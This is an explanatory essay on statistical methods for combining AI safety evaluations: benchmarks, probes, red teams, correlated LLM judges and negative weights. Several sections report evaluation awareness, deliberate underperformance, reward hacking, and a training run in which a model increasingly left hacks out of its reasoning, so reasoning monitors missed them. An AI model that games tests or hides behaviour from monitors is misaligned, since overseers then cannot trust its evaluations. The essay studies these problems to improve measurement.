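Suppose the model in the running example answers 8% of requests harmfully when it doesn't suspect a test and 2% when it does. If it recognises two thirds of the benchmark prompts as tests, the benchmark will read

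⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 8 = 4%.

Recognition alone would then explain the benchmark's entire bias of −4 points. If the model also suspected a test in some real conversations, the true rate would be below 8% and the bias closer to zero. The size of the bias is the difference between the recognition rates in testing and in use, multiplied by the six-point change in behaviour.

To measure how a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test, researchers can write each request in two versions, one with signs of a test and one without, and assign the versions at random. This is better than comparing responses that mention a test with those that don't, because the prompts that look most like tests may also be the crudest, which a model would refuse anyway. Researchers can also try to suppress the recognition inside the model by altering the activations associated with it.

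Neither kind of intervention is likely to remove recognition completely, so the tester has to extrapolate to zero recognition. Suppose more realistic prompts reduce recognition from two thirds to one third, and the harmful share rises from 4% to 6%. Removing the remaining third should add another two points, for a rate of 8%. If recognition had actually fallen only to one half, the same rise would imply a rate of 12% without recognition. The correction therefore depends on measuring recognition accurately, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

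An evaluation can also make a model look less safe than it is. A model that takes an elaborate scenario for fiction may play along and do things it wouldn't do if it thought the consequences were real. The usual assumption that models behave better under test seems reasonable for simple requests for harmful information, but testers using long staged scenarios should establish the direction of the bias by experiment.

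When an evaluation measures a capability, the corresponding concern is that a model performs worse than it could because it is being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance together in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why this bias is hard to bound. A model can hide its ability to tell apart inputs that look the same to its evaluator. Suppose an evaluator can tell red from blue but can't see shades of red. A model that can't tell red from blue must answer both in the same way, and the evaluator will notice. But a model that distinguishes shades of red can answer as if it didn't, and the evaluator will see nothing unusual. A passed test therefore sets a minimum on what the model can distinguish,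 but no maximum.

No test of behaviour can therefore detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. Mahran concludes that a developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating. The proof covers only exact imitation, and a real model might make mistakes that reveal the pretence. Mahran also discusses published cases in which further elicitation recovered a hidden ability. The result is best read as a limit on certainty, and it does not estimate how often models underperform on purpose.

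The theory also shows that adding another instrument doesn't always help. A second copy of a test lowers the variance of the BLUE estimate as long as its random errors are independent, but in Mahran's framework, an additional monitor improves the evaluation only if it can tell apart inputs that no existing monitor can. The response-pattern checks described earlier have a similar weakness, since they missed most models that were more cautious on every prompt.

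### Probes on unfamiliar text

A simple probe computes a score as a weighted sum of a model's activations. Developers choose the weights so that harmful and harmless training examples get different scores. If the harmful examples are also longer, or more often come from chats, the scores can depend on those features too. The scores may then shift on another kind of text, such as the logs of an AI agent, even if the share of harmful content is the same.

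In an invented example, a probe gives harmless conversations an average score of 0 and harmful ones 2.49, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 gives the false-alarm rate of 5% and the detection rate of 80% used earlier. The operator then applies the probe to new text in which 8% of conversations are harmful, and uses the old rates to estimate that share from the fraction flagged.

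| Shift in every score | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Estimated harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 2.6% | 71% | 4.0% |
| 0 | 5.0% | 80% | 8.0% |
| +0.3 | 8.9% | 87% | 13.6% |

A shift of less than a third of a standard deviation halves the estimate or raises it by 70%, depending on its direction. The probe ranks conversations equally well in all three rows, so the operator would not notice the shift from the quality of the ranking.

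If the detection rate on the new text is *d*′ and the false-alarm rate is *f*′, the bias of the converted reading is

[(d′ − d)·p + (f′ − f)·(1 − p)] / (d − f).

With these numbers, a one-point rise in the false alarm rate adds 1.2 points to the estimate, while a one-point drop in the detection rate subtracts only 0.1. False alarms matter more because harmless conversations are far more common than harmful ones. To produce the probe's bias of −2 points in the running example, the detection rate would have to fall from 80% to 61%, or the false alarm rate from 5.0% to 3.4%.

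Gao's tests of probes on AI agents, described earlier, suggest that evaluations can err in either direction. If the detection rate is 80% and the true harmful share is 8%, the two thresholds that gave nearly twice the intended false alarms would make the estimate 11 or 13 percentage points too high. For the probe that caught no unsafe cases, the conversion would turn a true share of 8% into an estimate slightly below zero, if the probe's false-alarm rate were the intended 5%.

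The limit that Mahran describes for tests of behaviour also applies to tests that use a model's activations. If a probe gives the same low score to an internal state with the property of interest and one without it, that score cannot show that the property is absent.

### When training changes the bias

Even a carefully measured bias can become outdated when a developer trains the model further. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a case of reward hacking at Google, in which a model takes shortcuts to score well without doing the task as intended. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions.

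*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's safety report on a run with a penalty on the model's reasoning. Over the run, the use of terms related to hacking fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned hacks about equally often throughout, so the penalty is the likely cause. However, the penalized run was small and not part of any production model.

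These figures show how a monitor could give a false impression of progress. A monitor that reads the reasoning and catches all the hacks the model mentions, and only those, would catch 88.8% of hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, the number caught would be 0.636 × 1.26 / 0.888, or 90%, of what it was at the start. The monitor would therefore show a 10% fall in hacking.

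Dividing the number caught by 0.888, a correction measured at the start, would give the right answer at first but one that is 28% too low by the end. By then the correct divisor would be 0.636, and the analyst could find it only by checking solutions again without relying on the reasoning.

### Carrying a correction to the next model

Differences between models can be even larger than the change within a single model's training in Google's run. In Gringras's study, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy questions by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. A tester who had measured the effect on Opus and used it to correct Llama's direct score would have been off by 35.6 points, compared with 18.8 points if they had left the score uncorrected.

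Averaging over models would not have helped much either. The models gave non-sycophantic answers 33.8% of the time when asked directly and 34.5% of the time across all four conditions, so the average correction for using a scaffold was about one point, far less than the effects on those two models.

Corrections can also go out of date between models from the same developer. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. A tester who used the older model's figure to adjust a result measured with Astra's safeguards off would have assumed that nearly five times as many requests get through as actually do.

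The direction of a bias is often easier to predict for a new model than its size. A setup error that gives models a head start on a simulated network is unlikely to lower their success rate, and a short time limit can't make a model look more capable than it is. These biases come from the design of the test, so their directions should hold for new models, but their sizes depend on the model's ability. For example, a head start would have almost no effect on the success rate of a model that could easily break into the network without one.

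A model's evaluation awareness, the effect of a scaffold on its sycophancy, and the share of its hacks that it leaves unmentioned all depend on how developers trained it. After substantial new training, evaluators need to recheck the sign of biases like these as well as their size.

With measurements on several earlier models, an analyst can at least estimate how uncertain a carried-over correction is. If Opus and Llama were the extremes among Gringras's six models, and the effects were roughly normal, the standard deviation between models was about 14 points. The average of the six would then predict the effect on a seventh model with a typical error of about 15 points. The analyst could enter the average as the expected bias and 15 points as its spread, as Turner and colleagues did for medical studies. The corrected reading would get very little weight next to any instrument with a smaller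 total error.

A spread of 15 points would be too large for the running example, because harmful shares of 4% or 8% have less room to vary than a sycophancy score near 34%. A tester would need to estimate the spread from the same kind of test on several comparable models. With measurements from only one earlier model, the tester would have to choose it by judgment.

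## When evaluations make the same mistakes

So far, the random errors in the running example have mostly been independent. In practice, one team often builds several instruments from the same prompts, scores them with the same judge and runs them under the same conditions, so their results can be wrong in the same way. But results can be correlated for three reasons, and only one of them belongs in the error covariance matrix *V*.

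### Three kinds of dependence

Scores can correlate across models simply because the models differ. If one model answers 2% of requests harmfully and another 10%, a benchmark and a probe will both tend to score the first model lower, even if their errors are independent. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared the rankings of 24 models on published safety tests with their rankings on newly generated adversarial prompts. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1, was −0.016 for the average of nine published tests and 0.670 for the average of the seven that measure refusal of harmful requests. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the median correlation between benchmarks of AI agents was only 0.22 across 18 models.

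A high correlation between models' scores on different evaluations favours pooling them, as with the safety benchmarks discussed earlier, but a high correlation between the evaluations' errors suggests they are redundant. An analyst who entered the score correlation of 0.67 in *V*, which describes errors, would treat evidence for pooling as evidence of redundancy.

Benchmarks that share prompts can have correlated random errors when testers run them on the same model. Suppose two benchmarks have 1,500 prompts each, with 750 in common, and the model always answers a given prompt the same way. If the shared prompts happen to draw unusually many harmful answers, both readings will tend to be too high. The correlation between the errors equals the share of prompts in common, which is 0.5 here. *V* describes this dependence.

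Shared test conditions usually cause a common bias instead. If two capability tests both stop the model too early, both readings are too low in every repetition, and *V* doesn't include this constant shift.

A shared judge can cause either a common bias or correlated random errors. A judge that misses a quarter of harmful answers lowers a true rate of 8% to 6% on every evaluation it scores, a common bias of −2 percentage points. If testers use a new version of the judge in each round, and some versions are lenient and others strict, the shift varies between rounds and becomes a correlated random error. The analyst therefore has to specify what would change if the evaluations were repeated.

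If the evaluations share a bias of unknown direction, the analyst can still treat it as a random draw with standard deviation *t*, but then adds *t*² to every entry of *V*, not just the diagonal. The draw shifts all the readings equally, so the weights stay the same and the combined variance grows by *t*². With a *t* of 2 points, the estimate from the three independent readings stays at 4.57%, but its standard error rises from 0.44 to 2.05 points.

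Disagreement between instruments can't reveal an error they all share, whether that error is constant or varies. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider judges whose scores combine a response's true quality, an error common to all the judges, and an error specific to each judge. Suppose ten judges have specific errors with a variance of 1. The expected variance of the scores around their average is then 0.9, whatever the size of the common error. But the error variance of the average is 0.1 without a common error, and 1.1 if the common error has a variance of 1. Afrin and Shihab prove that the common error can't be identified from the scores without trusted labels or further assumptions.

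### The effective number of readings

Suppose *k* readings have the same variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation *r*. The variance of their sum contains *k* terms of σ² and *k*(*k* − 1) terms of *r*σ². Dividing by *k*² gives

variance of the average = σ²·(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The average of *n* independent readings would have variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of readings,

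n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If *r* is 0.5, three readings are worth 1.5 independent ones, ten are worth 1.8, and a hundred are worth 1.98. As *k* grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*, here 2. BLUE can't do better, because with equal variances and equal correlations it is just the plain average.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. This effective number accounts only for random error, so a shared bias doesn't lower it.

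### Nine judges, and then ten

Kohli measured the effective number for the panel of nine language models whose correlation-based weights proved unstable. The models came from seven families, and each judged 1,000 items per task. The main task was to judge what one sentence implies about another, and the reference answer was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. On this task, the mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). At that correlation, adding more judges could raise the effective number to at most about 2.6.

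All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

| Task | Effective judges | Panel accuracy (%) | Best single judge (%) | Prediction for independent judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
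| Better explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| Better answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The best judge matched or beat the panel on every task. Kohli needed the reference answers to identify that judge, and choosing the best of nine on the same items used to score them inflates its score a little, though probably by less than its 6.5-point lead on SNLI.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and using the Dawid-Skene method, which infers each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges. That prediction is a demanding standard, because no weighting can make correlated judges independent, but the methods also failed to beat the best single judge on three of the four tasks.

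Choosing judges from different developers didn't solve the problem either. Pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for pairs from different developers. Rewording the prompt barely changed the effective number, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten judges made from five small open models, each prompted in two styles. On 1,133 pairs of answers from RewardBench, the mean error correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues had predicted that errors would be more correlated between judges that shared a prompt style or model family. On RewardBench, sharing a prompt style made no difference (0.000, with a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.014), and judges from the same family were less correlated,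 by 0.078. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, judges from the same family were more correlated, by 0.19, but the ten judges were still worth only 3.36 independent ones. Varying the family or the prompt doesn't guarantee independent errors.

More accurate judges can share more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three developers and averaged 92% accuracy on 400 of the pairs, but their error correlation was 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports higher correlations among more accurate models. However, it finds that sharing a developer has a substantial effect, which the two judge studies mostly do not find.

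A higher effective number of judges does not guarantee higher accuracy. Hossain and colleagues' mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges. On 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The difference was only seven pairs in the first comparison and ten in the second.

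The average correlation can also be low when a large group of judges makes the same errors. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 20% of the reference labels, choosing answer pairs on which the judges most sensitive to answer order would now support the wrong answer. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, although majority decisions became less reliable. The correlation fell because errors that one group makes and another avoids lower the average over all pairs of judges, even if the first group is large enough to win the vote. The experiment changed labels rather than judges, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to examine the individual entries of *V*.

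Some of the measured correlation could come from mistakes in the reference labels. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the labels looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. If the judges' errors are independent with a variance of 1, and the labels add noise with a variance of 0.5, every pair of judges will appear to have a correlation of 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. Label noise probably explains only part of the correlation, though. On the items where at least 80% of human annotators agreed, Kohli's nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent judges. When Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of their labels, the mean correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

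### From judges to instruments

Both studies look at judges on tasks with reference answers and measure whether two judges get the same item wrong, regardless of the direction of the mistake. Direction matters for a harmful-response rate, because a missed harmful answer and a false alarm cancel out. An analyst therefore can't copy a correlation of 0.39 or 0.21 into *V* for a benchmark and a probe.

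Using instruments with different designs does not guarantee independent errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language-model judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. In the cases where a decision model called Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected from independent errors. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The Decider is an adapted language model, so its design differs less from the judges' than it may seem. Human raters may also have followed unstated conventions, in which case some of the shared "errors" are reasonable readings of the instructions.

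Probes are a more promising way to get evaluations that make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, applied a probe and two text classifiers to about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. The better text classifier's scores had a lower rank correlation with the probe's scores than with the other text classifier's, although all three were trained on similar data. Combining the better text classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining it with the other text classifier, though Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights on the test data.

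That correlation is calculated across different exchanges, so it reflects real differences in harmfulness as well as errors. It also compares ways of classifying individual exchanges, not estimates of a model's harmful share. No published study appears to have measured the error correlations between a benchmark, a red-team exercise and a probe for a single model, so an analyst combining them has to assume values. A wrong assumption matters most when it makes a weight negative.

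### Negative weights

BLUE's weights must sum to 1, but individual weights can be negative. *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (Valassi and Chierici, 2013) illustrates this with three measurements of one quantity.

| Measurement | Value | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 103 | 3.87 | 0.4 |
| B1 | 99 | 4.00 | 0.9 |
| B2 | 101 | 8.00 | −0.3 |
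| Combined | 100 | 2.45 | 1.0 |

A's error is independent of the others, while the errors of B1 and B2 have a correlation of 0.875. B2's standard error is also twice B1's, so an error of 1 in B1 comes with an error in B2 of 0.875 × 2, or 1.75, in the same direction on average. Here B2 is higher than B1, so the most likely explanation is that both are too high, B2 more so. The gap of 2 implies that B1 is about 1 too high. Combining B1 and B2 alone therefore gives 98, which is lower than either of them, and adding A brings the estimate to 100.

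Although B2's weight is negative, including it lowers the standard error of the combined result from 2.78 to 2.45. Valassi and Chierici describe the less precise measurement as helping to remove an error that also affects the more precise one.

The less precise of two readings gets a negative weight when the correlation between their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard error to the larger. That ratio is 0.5 for the benchmark (4.0 ± 0.5) and the probe (6.0 ± 1.0).

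| Assumed correlation | Benchmark weight | Probe weight | Estimate (%) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.40 | 0.45 | 3.5 to 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 3.0 to 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 3.33 | 0.45 | 2.5 to 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | −0.57 | 2.86 | 0.37 | 2.1 to 3.6 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the probe's higher reading lowers the estimate to 2.86%, well below both readings. The standard error is also smaller than it would be with independent errors. An analyst who assumed this correlation would conclude that the model is comfortably below the 5% release limit, even though one instrument gave 6%.

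### Why a high correlation is not always cautious

Analysts who don't know a correlation sometimes assume that it is 100% and call this conservative. Valassi and Chierici show that the assumption is conservative only when all the weights are positive, because raising any correlation then increases the combined standard error. If a weight is negative, raising some of the correlations reduces the standard error.

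This can happen even if only part of each error is shared. Suppose the benchmark's standard error of 0.5 combines a shared part of 0.4 and an independent part of 0.3, and the probe's standard error of 1.0 combines a shared part of 0.8 and an independent part of 0.6. (The squares of the parts add up to the square of the total.) If the shared parts are fully correlated, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the overall correlation is 0.64 and the probe gets a negative weight. The combined standard error is largest when the correlation between the shared parts is 0.78. If the independent parts were much larger than the shared ones, assuming full correlation would be the cautious choice.

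The correlation that gives the largest standard error may not be the most cautious one to assume in a safety decision. In the table, a correlation of 0.5 gives the largest standard error, but a correlation of 0 gives the highest estimate and the highest upper limit, 5.3%. A regulator worried about underestimating harm should compare the upper limits as well as the standard errors.

Negative weights can also amplify bias. If the true rate is 8%, so that the benchmark has a bias of −4 points and the probe −2, the weights for a correlation of 0.9 give a combined bias of

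1.57 × (−4) − 0.57 × (−2) = −5.1 points,

which is worse than either instrument's own bias. With positive weights that sum to 1, the combined bias always lies between the smallest and largest of the individual biases.

The readings provide a partial check on the assumed correlation. Instruments with strongly correlated errors should usually agree more closely than independent ones with the same standard errors. The two-point gap between benchmark and probe is 1.8 times its standard error if their errors are independent, but 3.4 times if the correlation is 0.9. With that correlation, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand repetitions. An analyst who assumes 0.9 should therefore suspect that the correlation or the standard errors are wrong, or that the instruments have different biases.

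### When a negative weight is right

Lyons and Chapon (2018), in *Combining parameter values or p-values*, defend estimates that fall outside the range of the readings. If two readings have strongly correlated errors, both probably lie on the same side of the truth, with the more precise one closer to it, so it makes sense to extrapolate from the less precise reading past the more precise one.

When the correlation is exactly 1, the probe's error is always twice the benchmark's. If the benchmark's error is *e* and the true rate is θ, the readings give θ + *e* = 4 and θ + 2*e* = 6, so *e* is 2 and the true rate is 2.0%, with no random error left. An analyst who knew this relationship would be wrong to report a figure between 4% and 6%.

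But the answer depends on the assumed relationship between the errors. If the probe's error were 1.8 times the benchmark's instead of twice, the same readings would give a true rate of 1.5%. The relationship must also come from something that affects the probe more strongly than the benchmark. If a random error adds the same amount to both readings and the remaining errors are independent, the correlation can't exceed 0.5 in this example, because the covariance can't exceed the benchmark's error variance of 0.25. An analyst who claims a correlation of 0.8 or 0.9 should be able to explain why the shared error is larger in the probe.

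Valassi and Chierici suggest remedies for when nobody can determine the correlations properly. An analyst can reduce the assumed correlations until the combined standard error is as large as possible, or leave out some of the measurements. In the running example, starting from an assumed correlation of 0.9, the first remedy gives 4.0 ± 0.5, the same as dropping the probe. *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable* (2014) objects that such reductions are artificial. For example, reducing the correlations from all error sources by one common factor links sources that may have no physical connection. Lyons and Chapon often prefer not to combine highly correlated results. They recommend choosing one analysis for its expected sensitivity, without regard to its result, and using the others as confirmation.

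A tester could estimate the correlation by running both instruments on fresh batches of shared prompts, but would need many runs. If ten runs gave a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval for the true correlation would be about 0.34 to 0.95, assuming normal errors. Across that interval, the combined estimate for the original readings would vary from 4.2% to 2.5%. A hundred runs giving the same correlation would narrow the range of combined estimates to between 3.6% and 3.1%.

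## When the error sizes and correlations are guesses

The variances on the diagonal of the error covariance matrix *V* are uncertain, as are the correlations. A tester can calculate the variances from counts, but the usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), covers only the random variation in which prompts were chosen. Another judge, or the same judge with differently worded instructions, might have scored the same responses differently.

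### What the usual error bar leaves out

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured several of these sources at once. Four language models answered 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. Three judge models scored the 141 usable responses many times. The tests varied the wording of the judges' instructions and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. This design let Messing divide the variance of the average safety score among its sources.

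| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter than others | 43.8% |
| Responses differ within a category of harm | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Wording affects some judges differently from others | 12.4% |
| Everything else, including temperature | 6.3% |

In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than one that included all the sources of error.

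More prompts don't solve this problem. Leaving out the smaller terms, the variance of a score from *n* prompts and *m* judges is

(variance between prompts) / n + (variance between judges) / m.

Adding prompts shrinks only the first term. Suppose the choice of judge adds a random error of 1 percentage point to the benchmark in the running example, and the tester uses one judge.

| Prompts | Usual standard error (points) | Full standard error (points) | How often a "95%" interval contains the truth |
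|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 62% |
| 6,000 | 0.25 | 1.03 | 37% |
| 24,000 | 0.13 | 1.01 | 19% |

As items are added, the interval narrows but the error from the judge stays the same size. In a simulation Messing ran for an earlier version of the paper, coverage of nominal 95% intervals fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. Messing gave judge, wording and temperature equally large effects to make the mechanism visible, so the simulation doesn't show how bad the problem usually is.

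The omission also distorts the weights. Using the benchmark's full variance of 1.25 instead of 0.25 lowers its weight from 76% to 39%. This raises the combined estimate from 4.57% to 5.46%, so the model no longer passes the 5% release rule.

For the safety benchmark, Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design costing 120 times as much would cut it by only another 5%. The best way to spend a budget is less settled. The earlier version attributed more of the variance to disagreement about particular responses, which averages out over more items, and it ranked doubling the items as the most effective single change. Any estimate of how much judges differ is rough when there are only three of them.

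The usual error bar leaves out less of the error for tests with an answer key. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that needs no judge, differences between questions within a category accounted for 72.2% of the variance, while all the terms involving wording together accounted for 2.7%.

Rerunning one judge doesn't reveal how much the choice of judge matters. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four judge models at temperature zero, a setting that many evaluators treat as free of noise. Verdicts varied between identical runs by 0.13% for the steadiest judge and by 5% to 10% for the least steady. Of 15 expected rankings of one model above another, 12 held in every rerun of the main judge, but only 8 held for every judge.

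The target determines whether a judge's strictness belongs in *V*. If a release rule names the judges, their strictness is part of what the rule measures, and Messing's intervals are too wide, with coverage of 99% to 100%. If the target is the share of responses that are actually harmful, using the same judge in every evaluation causes the common bias described earlier.

### Weights estimated from a few runs

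A tester who doesn't trust the formula can run each instrument several times and estimate the variances from the scatter of the results. With few runs, these estimates are poor, and so are the weights based on them.

Suppose two instruments have independent, normal errors, and the tester estimates each variance from five runs. The table compares four ways of using the results. Using the more precise instrument alone gives a variance of 1.

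| True ratio of the variances | More precise instrument alone | Plain average | Estimated weights | Ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The plain average does better than the estimated weights even when one instrument's variance is twice the other's. When it is four times the other's, as with the benchmark and the probe, the estimated weights do better than the plain average but hardly better than the benchmark alone.

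The tester would not notice the loss, because the BLUE formula treats the estimated variances as exact. In the first row, the variance computed from the formula averages 0.40, while the actual variance is 0.60. The formula gives the most weight to whichever instrument happened to scatter least, and then treats that small scatter as the instrument's true error size.

Estimating correlations as well makes matters worse. Three instruments have six separate entries in *V*, and ten instruments have 55. If the tester estimates all of *V* from *k* joint runs of *n* instruments with normal errors, the expected variance of the combined estimate is

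(k − 2) / (k − n − 1)

times the variance with ideal weights. For three instruments and ten runs, the factor is 8/6, or 1.33. In the running example, this raises the variance from 0.190 to 0.254, slightly above the benchmark's own 0.25. The tester would have done just as well by ignoring the other two instruments. With a hundred runs the factor is only 1.02, but few developers will repeat a red-team exercise a hundred times.

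### The forecast combination puzzle

Economic forecasters ran into this problem decades ago. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) traces it to a 1969 proposal by Bates and Granger to weight forecasts using the variances and covariances of their errors, much as BLUE does. Later studies repeatedly found that a plain average did as well or better, a result Stock and Watson named the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

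The leading explanation is error in the estimated weights. Smith and Wallis showed in 2009 that estimated weights can be further from the ideal weights than equal weights are. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), this requires the ideal weights to be close to equal, which they are often enough for the result to matter. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, notes that the ideal weights are exactly equal when all the forecast errors have the same variance and every pair of them has the same covariance. It also cites Elliott, who calculated the possible gain from using ideal weights instead of equal ones and found it often too small to make up for estimation error.

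A plain average is not always safe. Qian and colleagues point out that forecasters usually discard poor forecasts before averaging, and that researchers may be less likely to publicise cases in which the plain average did badly. In their simulations, adding one poor or redundant forecast could substantially change the plain average's accuracy. In the running example, the plain average of the benchmark and the probe has a standard error of 0.56 points, and including the much noisier red team raises it to 0.76.

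The puzzle also doesn't prove that weights are unimportant. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests of forecast accuracy are poor at distinguishing two combinations of the same models, because noise in the models can hide even large differences due to the weights. So finding no significant difference between two sets of weights is weak evidence that they are equally good.

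Forecasters have a large advantage over safety testers because they eventually learn the outcome. Once next year's inflation figure is published, they can calculate how wrong each forecast was, including any bias. Safety testers can't get this check by repeating a benchmark.

For a handful of instruments, it seems best to fix simple weights in advance from rough knowledge of their precision, and to estimate correlations only when there are many joint runs. If the instruments are about equally precise, a plain average is hard to improve on. If one is unbiased and far more precise than the rest, the tester loses little by using it alone.

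### When a low reading gets too much weight

When an evaluation counts harmful answers, the count determines both the reading and its stated standard error. The usual formula gives a small standard error to a sample that happens to contain few harmful answers, so BLUE gives that sample more weight.

Suppose a tester draws two samples of 300 prompts from the same population and finds 8 harmful answers in one and 16 in the other. Pooling the counts gives 24 in 600, or 4.0%. But the stated variances are 0.87 for the lower reading and 1.68 for the higher one, so BLUE gives the lower reading 66% of the weight and returns 3.6%.

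These errors don't cancel over many repetitions. With two equal samples and a low harmful rate, the combined estimate is too low by almost exactly half a harmful answer per sample on average. That is about 4% of the true rate if each sample contains 12 harmful answers on average, and 25% if each contains only 2, so the bias is worst for rare harms. In the extreme case, a sample with no harmful answers gets all the weight, just as a cyber test with no failed runs would.

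*The bias of the unbiased estimator* (Lista, 2014) describes the same effect in counts of particle events and tests a remedy. The analyst combines the readings as usual, then recalculates every standard error as if each reading had equalled the combined value. The new errors give new weights and a new combined value, and the analyst repeats the process until the combined value stops changing. In the example with two samples, the recalculated errors are equal, so the estimate becomes 4.0% after one round. If one sample has no harmful answers, the analyst should start from the pooled rate, because a first estimate of zero would make every recalculated error zero.

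In the running example, the red team's standard error is 2.0 points partly because its reading is high. Recalculating lowers it to 1.6 and raises the benchmark's from 0.50 to 0.55. The red team's weight grows from 5% to 9%, and the combined estimate rises from 4.57% to 4.80%.

Lista simulated two readings whose errors had a fixed part and a part proportional to the reading. The study covered 500,000 combinations of error sizes and correlations, with 500,000 simulated pairs of readings for each. When the proportional parts were below 20%, the bias of ordinary BLUE ranged from −4% to +10%, though it reached +10% in very few cases. Repeating the calculation kept the bias to a few per cent or less in most cases. It sometimes did worse than ordinary BLUE, mostly when the proportional parts were very large, and the reported standard error could still be wrong.

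The remedy also assumes that every instrument has the same average reading. If the benchmark averages 4% and the red team 8% because one of them is biased, the original formula gives each the right random error, and recalculating both at 4.80% makes those error estimates less accurate. When all the readings are counts from the same population, the tester can pool the counts.

### Errors on errors

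An analyst can include doubt about the error sizes in the calculation instead of searching for the right ones. Canonero and Cowan (2024) do this for physics measurements in *Correlated Systematic Uncertainties and Errors-on-Errors in Measurement Combinations*. They treat each stated systematic error as an estimate with its own relative uncertainty, ε. If ε is 0.5, the stated error could easily be off by half.

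The method changes how heavily the fit penalises a large error. In an ordinary combination, a reading can sit far from the combined value only if its error is large, and an error of *z* standard errors carries a penalty of *z*². The new penalty is

(1 + 1/(2ε²)) · ln(1 + 2ε²z²).

With ε at 0.5, the penalty for a reading that is off by 1 standard error is 1.2 instead of 1, and the penalty for one that is off by 4 standard errors is 6.6 instead of 16. A reading far from the others therefore pulls the combined value less, because its stated error may have been too small. Disagreement among the readings also widens the interval, which it doesn't do in BLUE.

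Canonero and Cowan applied the method to 15 measurements of the top quark's mass from two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider. BLUE gave a combined mass of 172.51 ± 0.33 GeV. They then treated the sizes of the eight largest systematic errors as uncertain, one at a time. The combined mass never moved by more than 0.1 GeV. The interval grew noticeably for only one source, by about 10% when the size of that source's error was 50% uncertain.

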